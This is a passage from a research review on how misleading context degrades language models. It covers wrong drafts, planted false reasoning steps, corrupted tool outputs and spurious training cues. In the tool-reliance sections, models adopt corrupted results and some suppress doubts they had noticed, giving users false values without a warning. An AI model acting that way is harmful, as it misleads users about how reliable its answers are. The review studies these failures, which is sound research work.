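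Guo and colleagues also tested two models on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that are less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o's buggy lines exactly matched the old bug in 117 of 567 cases (about 21%). Gemma-7B's share was 19%, slightly higher than on Defects4J. Since only GPT-4o's share fell steeply, the results suggest that memorization explains much of its 82.6% on Defects4J, although the two collections also contain different kinds of code.

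A model can repeat a bug without having memorised it. In the `iterator2` example, the previous line probably takes `iterator1` from `p1`, so copying that line and changing only the first name would produce the same mistake. The researchers also judged each line by its similarity to the two known versions, without running the code, so a correct line written in an unusual way could count as buggy or irrelevant. In a check with ten volunteers, human judgements matched the automatic ones in 83.7% of cases.

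### Wrong drafts and contextual drag

The prompts for completing old code contained no errors, whereas *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put complete wrong solutions into the prompt. A draft is an earlier attempt at a solution that appears in the prompt. Contextual drag occurs when a wrong draft, which tends to influence the model's next solution, leads it towards structurally similar errors.

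They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks. Four were sets of competition mathematics problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The others were GPQA, MMLU-Redux (a revised version of MMLU), input prediction on CRUXEval, and the number puzzle Game of 24. Because of the cost, the researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro only on the mathematics problems.

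For each task, eight open-weight models first answered all the questions without a draft. The three most accurate then supplied the drafts, so a wrong draft was a plausible attempt by a capable solver. Some models therefore received drafts they had written themselves, while others received only drafts from different models. The researchers removed the reasoning traces from the drafts and kept only the written solutions.

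The researchers then kept only questions that had at least two right and two wrong answers from those three models. This left, for example, 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 211 of the 800 CRUXEval functions. Each model answered every remaining question 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two.

When there was a draft, the model was instructed to check it step by step, stop at the first fatal error and judge the draft correct or incorrect. The model then had to write a full solution, and could reuse sound ideas from the draft.

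The table shows accuracy without a draft and with one wrong draft, for six of the open-weight models:

| Model | CRUXEval input prediction | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.2% → 81.0% | 66.3% → 43.8% | 58.2% → 35.7% | 77.3% → 56.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.3% → 42.4% | 51.9% → 17.5% | 47.0% → 16.9% | 78.3% → 41.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 77.1% → 53.7% | 83.8% → 67.5% | 66.8% → 49.4% | 79.5% → 56.7% |
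| Nemotron-7B | 43.6% → 35.3% | 67.5% → 53.1% | 51.6% → 35.3% | 75.4% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% → 54.9% | 65.0% → 41.3% | 57.6% → 34.2% | 78.5% → 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% → 40.1% | 55.6% → 30.6% | 47.8% → 27.1% | 76.3% → 32.9% |

Every model in the table did worse on all four tasks. The losses on Game of 24 are especially striking because a model can check a draft with three short calculations. On CRUXEval, a wrong draft gives the model a specific wrong input to copy, as the false hints in CodeCrash did.

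A second wrong draft sometimes lowered accuracy much further. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Game of 24 fell from 43.4% with one draft to 25.5% with two. On the mathematics problems, the second draft had mixed effects. On HMMT 2024, a few models did slightly better with wrong drafts than without them, perhaps because the drafts contained some useful steps.

Asking for several answers did not solve the problem. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of five answers was right fell from 83.1% without a draft to 40.0% with one.

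The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on AIME 2025 and from 91.1% to 84.8% on HMMT 2025, but its scores on the 2024 editions barely changed. Its average loss across the four contests was about 3 points. The AIME 2025 result covers 13 problems with 16 answers each, so the drop is 12 more wrong answers out of 208. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 4 points on the same problems, but the paper's table lists the same three AIME 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

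Testing only selected questions makes the losses larger than they would be on a full benchmark. If wrong drafts had no effect on the other 20 problems in AIME 2024, gpt-oss-20b's loss of 34.4 points on the selected ten would shrink to 11.5 points on all thirty. The harder questions are still the relevant ones for systems that revise their answers, because a model has few wrong drafts to revise on questions it almost always gets right.

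### How much of the loss comes from the checking?

The prompts with a draft differed from the clean prompts in two ways, since they added both a wrong solution and the job of checking it. Cheng and colleagues also ran the tests with the draft but without the instruction to check:

| Model and task | No draft | Draft, no instruction to check | Draft and instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 41.3% | 17.5% |
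| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 46.6% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, CRUXEval | 61.3% | 45.1% | 42.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, CRUXEval | 89.2% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.2% |

A wrong draft alone lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on AIME 2024 by about 11 points, and the instruction to check the draft lowered it by another 24. The combined drop is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a wrong draft misleads this model. On CRUXEval, most of the model's drop remained without the instruction, so that result is better evidence that the draft itself has an effect.

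Cheng and colleagues conclude that explicit checking partly helps. It did help Nemotron-32B and Qwen3-32B on GPQA, but both gpt-oss models did worse on seven of the eight tasks when told to check. Checking may take up effort that would otherwise go into solving the problem, or going through the draft line by line may make the models more likely to continue its approach. Asking a model to check a wrong solution to a different problem before answering would help separate these explanations, because the model would do the same work but have nothing relevant to copy.

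The draft's position in the prompt also affects accuracy, but not in a consistent direction. Putting the question first and the draft in the middle of the instructions raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA from 35.7% to 42.5% but lowered its accuracy on CRUXEval from 81.0% to 55.5%.

### Measuring copied structure with Game of 24

Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24 to measure whether a new solution resembles the wrong draft, which accuracy doesn't show. In this game, the player has to make 24 from four given whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once.

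Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which equals 36. The expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet:

```
        ×
       / \
      ×   4
     / \
    +   3
   / \
  1   2
```

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into another. Each change adds, removes or relabels a single number or operation. Here are two correct answers to the same puzzle and their distances from the draft:

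| Answer | Changes needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 = 24 | Relabel the lower × as + | 1 |
| (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) = 24 | Remove the lower ×, swap the labels 2 and 3, add a + above 2 and 4 | 4 |

Swapping two labels counts as two changes. The first answer keeps the draft's layout and corrects one operation, while the second reaches 24 in a different way.

For each puzzle, the researchers measured the distance between the wrong draft and the model's answers, both when the model was given the draft and when it was not. The answers were clearly closer to the draft on average when the model was given it, so the draft had influenced how the models built their expressions. The difference remained when the researchers removed the sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas, and when they gave the models two drafts and measured each answer's distance to the nearer one.

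Changing one operation in a failed attempt is a reasonable way to solve the puzzle, so a short distance is not itself a mistake, as the first answer in the table shows. The distances show that models kept part of the draft's structure, and the accuracy scores show that they failed more often, but neither result shows that the kept structure caused the failures. Comparing the distances of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle would test this more directly.

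Cheng and colleagues also describe the result as evidence about the models' internal reasoning. But the trees come only from the final expressions, and a model might try several other layouts in its reasoning trace before returning to one that resembles the draft.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

If models failed only because they mistook wrong drafts for correct ones, a reliable warning should fix the problem. In another test, the researchers repeatedly labelled the draft as incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer. These are some of the results:

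| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, no label | Draft labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, CRUXEval | 61.3% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-32B, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |
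| Nemotron-32B, MMLU-Redux | 67.3% | 32.7% | 80.3% |

The label often recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely all of it. For gpt-oss-20b, it almost removed the loss on Game of 24 and made no difference on AIME 2024. On AIME 2024, gpt-oss-120b lost more accuracy with the labelled draft than with the unlabelled one. The prompt still included an instruction to walk through the draft, so the effort of checking it may explain part of the remaining loss for the gpt-oss models.

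MMLU-Redux was the exception. Five of the six models scored higher on it with a labelled draft than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this benchmark depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that its questions are multiple-choice. Learning that one of four options is wrong raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. GPQA has the same format, so the label may have helped models there too, hiding part of the harm the draft caused.

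The researchers also examined only those answers in which the model, on its own, explicitly judged the draft "incorrect", and compared them with answers to the same questions without a draft. Nemotron-7B scored 83.1% on AIME 2025, up from 67.8% without a draft, so a wrong draft may have helped it once it recognised the error. However, gpt-oss-20b scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, down from 51.9% without a draft.

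Keeping only the answers in which the model judged the draft correctly favours attempts in which it was reasoning well, so Nemotron-7B's apparent gain could come from this selection. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more informative because its accuracy stayed low despite the same bias.

### Why repeated revision can lower accuracy

Some systems have a model revise its own answer several times, which assumes that each version will be at least as good as the last. When Cheng and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b, its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead sampled separate answers and chose the most common one, results improved steadily as the number of answers grew.

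The drafts in this test were the model's own previous answers, some right and some wrong. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are right, $a$ the chance that the model stays right after a right draft, and $b$ the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The accuracy after one revision is

$$p_{\text{next}} = pa + (1-p)b.$$

As a rough illustration, take gpt-oss-20b's scores on the selected AIME 2024 problems, which give $p = 0.519$ without a draft and $b = 0.175$ with a wrong one. For the first revision not to lower accuracy, $a$ must be at least

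$$1 - \frac{(1-0.519)\times 0.175}{0.519} \approx 0.84.$$

The model would have to keep about 84% of its right answers to maintain its accuracy. If it kept 80%, accuracy would fall to about 50% after one revision and settle near 47% after many. The real figures would differ, because the 17.5% was measured on drafts from other models, and a model's own wrong answers tend to be on the questions that are hardest for it.

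Revision can also raise accuracy if a model corrects enough of its mistakes. In the study, correct drafts generally improved results. The reported decline was in a model that incorrect drafts affected severely, so it doesn't show that repeated revision would make GPT-5 or a newer model worse.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a failed early attempt might similarly influence later ones within a single long reasoning trace. They did not test this, but it would fit the board-game example from Gema and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4 reached the simple answer of 2 and then returned to the percentages it had been discussing.

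### One altered step

A single false step can be enough to mislead a small reasoning model, according to Promptfoo's *Adversarial Context Reasoning Brittleness*, an entry in a catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities. The entry describes results from *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), which tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave a model part of a worked solution containing one false statement and had it continue from there.

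One example changes 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. Another changes $(n-1)d$ to $(n+1)d$, as in the formula for a term of a sequence that rises by a constant amount. Suppose the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence that starts at 3 and rises by 2. The correct answer is 3 + 9 × 2 = 21. Continuing from the false subtraction gives 3 + 8 × 2 = 19, and using the false formula gives 3 + 11 × 2 = 25. The wrong answer would help show which altered step the model had followed.

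The models reportedly continued from the false step to a wrong answer even on problems they could otherwise solve. The proposed explanation is that their training rewarded correct final answers but used only clean prompts, so they never learned to recover from planted errors. But models also make their own mistakes during such training and can earn a reward by correcting them, so they should have had some practice at recovery. Planted errors might be harder to notice because they appear in otherwise sound work without any sign of doubt.

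Promptfoo also reports that stronger reasoning models were more vulnerable, but gives no accuracy figures for this or the main result. The catalogue lists no independent reproduction, and all four models are small, so this is much weaker evidence than the results on complete drafts.

### Requests with a faulty premise

People can also make mistakes in the request itself, and a model that notices one can point it out before writing any code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models do this. Their benchmark, FPBench, takes 600 programming problems and makes three faulty versions of each, for a total of 1,800. The first version adds false comments or hints like those in CodeCrash. The second leaves out one randomly chosen type of information, such as the constants or the operators. The third leaves out the piece of information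 calculated to be second most important to a correct solution.

Two of the three methods therefore leave the request incomplete but add nothing false. In one example, a request to sum odd numbers lacks key terms, so the model must guess or ask what the user wants.

The researchers gave 15 models the damaged problems, first as they were and then with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows how often some of the models reported the fault, and the average length of their answers in tokens:

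| Model | Reported without prompting | Reported when told to check | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, damaged problem | Tokens, damaged and told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 57% | 77% | 1,756 | 2,493 | 2,734 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 63% | 512 | 544 | 612 |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 68% | 273 | 296 | 388 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% | 295 | 314 | 554 |
| o3-mini | 16% | 68% | 363 | 470 | 853 |
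| o4-mini | 12% | 71% | 545 | 599 | 852 |

All 15 models reported more faults when told to check for them, and for most the rate at least doubled. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could apparently spot many faults that they didn't mention unprompted. Without the instruction to check, R1 reported the most faults and o4-mini the fewest, although both are reasoning models.

These rates don't show how often the damaged requests led to wrong code. If a request lacks a constant but its examples make the value obvious, a model may infer the correct value without mentioning that it was missing. Li and colleagues would count that as a failure to report the fault, although the user might be happy with the code.

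The rates with the instruction to check may also overstate how well models detect errors. The researchers tested that instruction only on damaged problems, so a model that reported an error in every request would score very well. Testing it on the 600 original problems would show how often models raise false alarms.

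## Wrong results returned by code execution and other tools

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, for example by writing a program and reading its output before answering. The output becomes part of the prompt, as a comment or a draft does, but the model has better reason to rely on it because Python, for example, makes far fewer arithmetic mistakes than a language model. Tools can still return wrong results, for instance when a search engine finds an outdated page or the model's own program contains a mistake.

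Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered the tools' results before the models saw them. The tools were a web search, a Python code executor, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that summarises a document for the first.

### Adoption and override rates

The adoption rate is how often injected false content appears in the final answer, among cases where the content reached the model. A high rate is not always a fault, because a model has to rely on search results for news more recent than its training data.

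The researchers therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items the model answers correctly without the tool. They asked each question three times without the tool and included it if at least two answers were right. Suppose a model solves 200 of 300 problems by this standard. If it later gives the tool's false value for 70 of those 200, its override rate is 35%.

### Changing the output of a correct program

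The code executor test used 300 problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. A typical problem asked for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, to three decimal places. The model's code ran normally, but the researchers then changed every number in its printed output. They multiplied or divided each number by

$$r = 1 + \frac{p}{100},$$

where $p$ sets the size of the error. For half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

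If the true output is 240 and $p$ is 10, then $r$ is 1.1. An upward error gives 264 and a downward error gives 240 / 1.1, or about 218.18. With the sign reversed, these become −264 and −218.18. Moderate errors used $p$ from 1 to 100, and large errors used $p$ from 101 to 10,000, so a large error multiplied or divided the true output by a factor of about 2 to 101.

The factor stayed the same throughout each problem, so rerunning the same program would return 264 again, which could look like confirmation. But a model could still discover the error with the same tool, because a program that tests whether 24 × 10 equals 264 prints "False", which contains no number to change.

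With moderate errors, the average adoption rate was 35.5% and the average override rate was 33.5%. The table shows nine of the models:

| Model | Correct without tool | Adoption, moderate errors | Override, moderate errors | Override, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 47.0% |
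| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without the tool, but gave the tool's false value on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Skill at arithmetic does not explain this, because GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer 30B were about equally accurate without the tool, yet GPT-5.4-nano gave the false value on 60.2% of the problems it could solve and Muse Glimmer 30B on 4.7%.

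Both Qwen models tested with and without reasoning adopted moderate errors less often with it. Reasoning also made the bigger model less likely to adopt large errors, but the smaller model's adoption rate for these rose from 26.8% to 30.9%, which could be due to chance.

### Which false numbers the models accepted

Models were much less likely to adopt a false result when its sign was reversed. With moderate errors, they adopted 56.3% of false results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. On problems they could solve without the tool, the figures were 50.9% and 15.5%. The overall average of 35.5% therefore understates how often models accept plausible-looking errors.

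The size of the error mattered less. The average override rate fell from 33.5% with moderate errors to 22.7% with large ones, and GPT-5.4-nano's fell only from 60.2% to 54.8%.

Models adopted the tool's false results least often for addition (13.0%) and most often for logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to check by eye. gpt-oss-120b adopted every false logarithm, even when it could calculate the correct one without the tool, and although about half had the wrong sign.

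On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers, seven models had an average override rate of 21.4%, ranging from 0.3% to 35.7%. None of those errors reversed the sign, so models may have more chances to notice a wrong value in word problems. The comparison with the simpler problems is inexact, though, because the seven models were only half of the original group.

### False search results and reports

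In the search test, a language model rewrote real search results to support a wrong answer. The test used 418 factual questions and three kinds of wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Another was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", and the third was an invented name.

On average, models adopted 68.0% of plausible answers, 36.9% of invented ones and 12.6% of unrelated ones. The override rate for plausible answers was 56.4%. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading the altered results.

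Relying on a search is more reasonable when the facts may have changed since the model's training. Models did adopt the false results more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). But they still adopted them more than half the time for facts that never change, so the chance of newer information explains only part of the problem. The altered results also omitted the right answer, which left the models with no correct source to weigh against the false ones.

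Stronger models were still vulnerable to false search results. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates of 33% to 40%. These estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 was 14% to 55%. Yang and colleagues did not run these four models on the code executor, where the differences between models were largest.

For the sub-agent, the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer architecture, described it as using convolution instead of attention. Average adoption was 40.1% and the override rate was 26.8%. Models adopted false claims more often for papers published after their training data ended (55.4%) than for older papers (24.0%).

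Another test with sub-agents produced an override rate of 91.9%, but this number is misleading. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. Without its report, they got 40.3% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the answers they supposedly knew must therefore have been lucky guesses, which it makes sense to abandon when a report contradicts them.

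### Two wrong tools in a row

Errors add up when one tool's result feeds into the next step. In 54 tasks, six models used two tools to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. Accuracy was about 98% to 99% when both tools worked. When both returned false results, it fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with a search tool and a code executor.

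These scores are close to what two separate chances of error would produce. With the search and code executor, models adopted 62.6% of the false facts and 52.7% of the false calculations. If the two were independent, models would avoid both errors in about

$$(1-0.626)\times(1-0.527)\approx 0.18$$

of cases. The actual accuracy was slightly higher. The researchers did not corrupt one tool at a time in these tasks, so the results don't show whether a false fact makes a model more likely to accept a false calculation.

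### Tool results compared with numbers from the user

Six of the models also received the false information in other forms. In one version it came from the user, and in another it appeared under the heading "Context". These are the average adoption rates:

| False information | As a tool result | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
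| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only the code output had much more influence as a tool result than when it came from the user. The models almost always rejected a wrong number from the user, perhaps because they solved the problem themselves and paid little attention to the user's number. Correct numbers from the user led to slightly lower accuracy than correct tool results, which fits this explanation.

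The two versions differed in more than the source of the number. In the tool version, the model had written the code that produced the number, and the prompt included the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem". A fairer test would keep the instructions and tool access the same and change only whether the number came from the user or the executor.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Some models repeated results they had identified as suspicious. Qwen3-235B with reasoning gave a false moderate-error value from the code executor in 173 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 of these runs and the correct value in 111, but only 12 of the answers included a warning to the user. Qwen3-30B mentioned the correct value in 259 of 355 such runs, but none of its answers included a warning. Similarly, on the board-game question, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the total could be just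 2 and then answered 26.

The count of conflicts probably overstates real doubt, because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. Mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence, since a model that writes down the right number had it available. GPT-5.4-nano mentioned the correct value in only 0.4% of cases, but OpenAI provides summaries instead of full reasoning traces, so the model's real rate could be much higher.

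Nearly every model also ran more code when the results were false. This suggests that the models detected a problem, although repeating a calculation could only produce the same false number. Across the search and code tests, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which often warned about search results, the figure was 1.5%.

### Is it a mistake to trust a calculator?

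People don't normally redo a calculator's sums by hand, and nothing in the prompts suggested that the executor would change its output. Trusting the executor may therefore be a good policy that failed because of how the researchers designed the test. The override rates weaken this objection, because they show that models gave false values on problems they could have solved.

But the two conditions used different prompts. Without the tool, the instruction was "Solve the problem yourself". With the tool, a model might accept the output without attempting the calculation, so it did not necessarily give up an answer it had already reached.

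*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and the available actions the same and changed only what the tool returned. In a small test with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems when the tool returned correct results, 52% when it returned no useful information and 14% when it returned false results.

The same numbers show when trusting the calculator is worthwhile. Suppose it works properly on a share $q$ of problems and returns false results on the rest. Using it beats getting no information if

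$$83q + 14(1-q) > 52,$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 55%. A real calculator is far more reliable than this. The threshold may be somewhat too low, because the model was still working through a procedure built around tool calls and might have scored above 52% if simply asked to solve the problems. Even so, the objection is right that a model should normally trust a calculator.

This doesn't justify accepting a negative logarithm when the answer must be positive, or writing down the correct value and then reporting a different one. In those cases, the model has specific evidence against the result, and it could check again or tell the user about the disagreement without treating every calculation as suspect.

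Persistent errors also do more harm than a single early one. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B searched for answers to questions that require several facts and was scored on word overlap with the right answer. It scored 44.8 with correct results, 39.1 when an early result was false but later searches worked, 22.3 with no results, and 4.7 with text from the wrong pages. Yang and colleagues' corrupted executor produces persistent errors, so its effects are probably larger than those of an occasional fault.

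Some evidence suggests that ordinary tool errors have a similar effect. *ToolGate* (2026) examined a sample of tool calls by agents that answer questions about images. In 309 of these calls, the agent had the right answer before the call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent then changed to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%). But a language model labelled which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its labels differed in at least one respect on 35% of the calls. Some answers might also have changed without a wrong output.

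### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

A tool can work correctly and still return a misleading result when the model's program is wrong. If a model is adding up the prices 4, 6 and 10 but writes `sum(prices[1:])`, Python will leave out the first price and return 16 instead of 20, without reporting an error.

In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. The model gave 16 answers to each of 60 competition problems, of which 345 were correct and 615 incorrect. All the code ran without an error in 36.0% of the incorrect answers, while at least one piece of code failed in 39.4% of the correct ones.

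The researchers suggest that an error message can help by forcing the model to reconsider, while code that runs may lead it to stop too early. They attribute the whole 36.0% to code that ran but had faulty logic. The count does not establish this, since the model could also have misread a correct output or made a mistake elsewhere in the solution.

The percentages still imply that answers were correct more often when all the code ran (about 49%) than when some of it failed (about 26%). Harder problems probably cause both more failed code and more wrong answers, so this comparison doesn't show that error messages are harmful. But about half of the answers were wrong even when all the code ran, so a model would be wrong to treat successful execution as proof that its answer is correct.

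### When a model rejects a correct result

Models can also rely too little on a tool. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open-weight models trained to combine written reasoning with code. They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Between 40% and 60% of the incorrect solutions contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's output. The model followed its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts.

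In one case, the problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is

$$x^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9\right)^2.$$

This is smallest when $x^2 = 16$, which gives 16 + 1 = 17. The code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored" and found that, for each of four models, it made up at least 15% of the model's errors on each of four sets of problems.

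Looking only at errors exaggerates how often models reject correct results, because a model that accepts a correct result usually answers correctly, and such cases rarely appear among the errors. The instructions may also have mattered. The prompt for SimpleTIR, a family of models, described code results as merely auxiliary and allowed the model to disbelieve them, while Yang and colleagues told models to use the tool. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that models are bad at judging when to trust a result. Xu and colleagues also tested a method for improving this judgement, which a later section covers.

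An earlier test of GPT-4o showed that a user's hint can lead a model to reject its own correct output. The test used 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some with a hint in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The hint lowered accuracy by about five percentage points whether the model reasoned in words (from 88.2% to 83.0%) or wrote and ran Python (from 95.8% to 90.7%).

Usually the code was right and the model misrepresented its output. One problem was to find the chance that a random group of four students, from a class of 28, would include at least two of the top three in geography. The code correctly returned about 0.0452, which is 37/819. The model then wrote that this equalled 51/3448, the option the user had suggested, although that fraction is about 0.015.

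Less often, the program itself produced the suggested answer. In a question about a row of lamps, the code treated two related events as independent and returned 0.5, which matched the user's suggestion of 1/2. The correct answer was 7/20. The suggestion may have influenced how the model wrote the program, but the model could also have made this mistake without it.

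## Training experiments that plant a shortcut

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added misleading text to the prompt of a trained model. A model can also pick up a shortcut during training, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output). To study this, researchers plant a cue in the training data, train a model on that data, and then test it on examples where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

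### How training rewards a shortcut

Training repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. A common choice is

$$L = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss depends only on $p$ and not on how the model arrived at it. A cue that usually accompanies the right answer therefore lowers the loss, just as working out the answer does.

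Suppose a model is learning to judge whether answers to history questions are correct. Half of the training answers are correct. A year appears in 90% of the correct answers and in 10% of the incorrect ones. A model that ignores the years and guesses gives each verdict a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. A model that goes by the year alone is right 90% of the time, and its average loss is

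$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

Now suppose the model can also check the facts, and that its checks are right 80% of the time whether or not the answer contains a year. The best way to combine the two is to multiply their odds, which are 9 to 1 for the year and 4 to 1 for the check. When they disagree, the year wins by 9 to 4. The last column of the table shows what happens if the link is reversed at test time, so that a year appears in 10% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones:

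| What the model uses | Training loss | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| Fact check only | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| Year only | 0.33 | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 0.25 | 90% | 10% |

Using both the shortcut and fact-checking gives the lowest training loss, so training pushes the model to use both. On any test that resembles the training data, a model that uses both also scores higher than one that only checks facts. But when the link between the shortcut and the correct answer is reversed, the model gets 90% of the answers wrong, even though it checks facts as well as before.

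If the fact checks were right 95% of the time, their odds of 19 to 1 would outweigh the year, and accuracy would stay at 95% even if the link were reversed. A cue is therefore most dangerous when the model finds the real task hard. Real training may stop before it reaches the best combination, and a model that has already learned a lot doesn't start by guessing.

The proportions in this example are realistic. In the training set that McCoy and colleagues examined, about 89% of the relevant examples fit the word-overlap rule. Selecting examples can also create a cue without changing any text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews, in which all the positive reviews mention the ambiance and none of the negative ones do. The test set contains 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern, where only the negative reviews mention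 the ambiance.

### Planted features and three training methods

Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the model on responses labelled individually as good or bad.

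The researchers applied these methods to three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a passage, and writing under constraints such as ending every sentence with a given word. The researchers planted two kinds of feature. In "feature ambiguity", correct responses contain something unnecessary, such as a date, that incorrect ones lack. In "distributional narrowness", the training examples cover only a small part of the task, such as problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5.

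Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training pairs. These figures differ from the 90% and 10% in the history example, which gave the share of correct and incorrect answers containing the cue. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models as the affected share rises from 10% to 90%:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, common words in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
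| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Passages, common words in correct answers | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passages, dates in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passages, answer always late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passages, correct response always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
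| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On two other writing tasks, average scores never exceeded 14%, so they reveal little.

Planting words and dates hardly affected accuracy, but it may still have affected the models, because a model that adds a needless date to every answer can still be right. Some of the dates were also needed. In one published training example, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the date is the answer.

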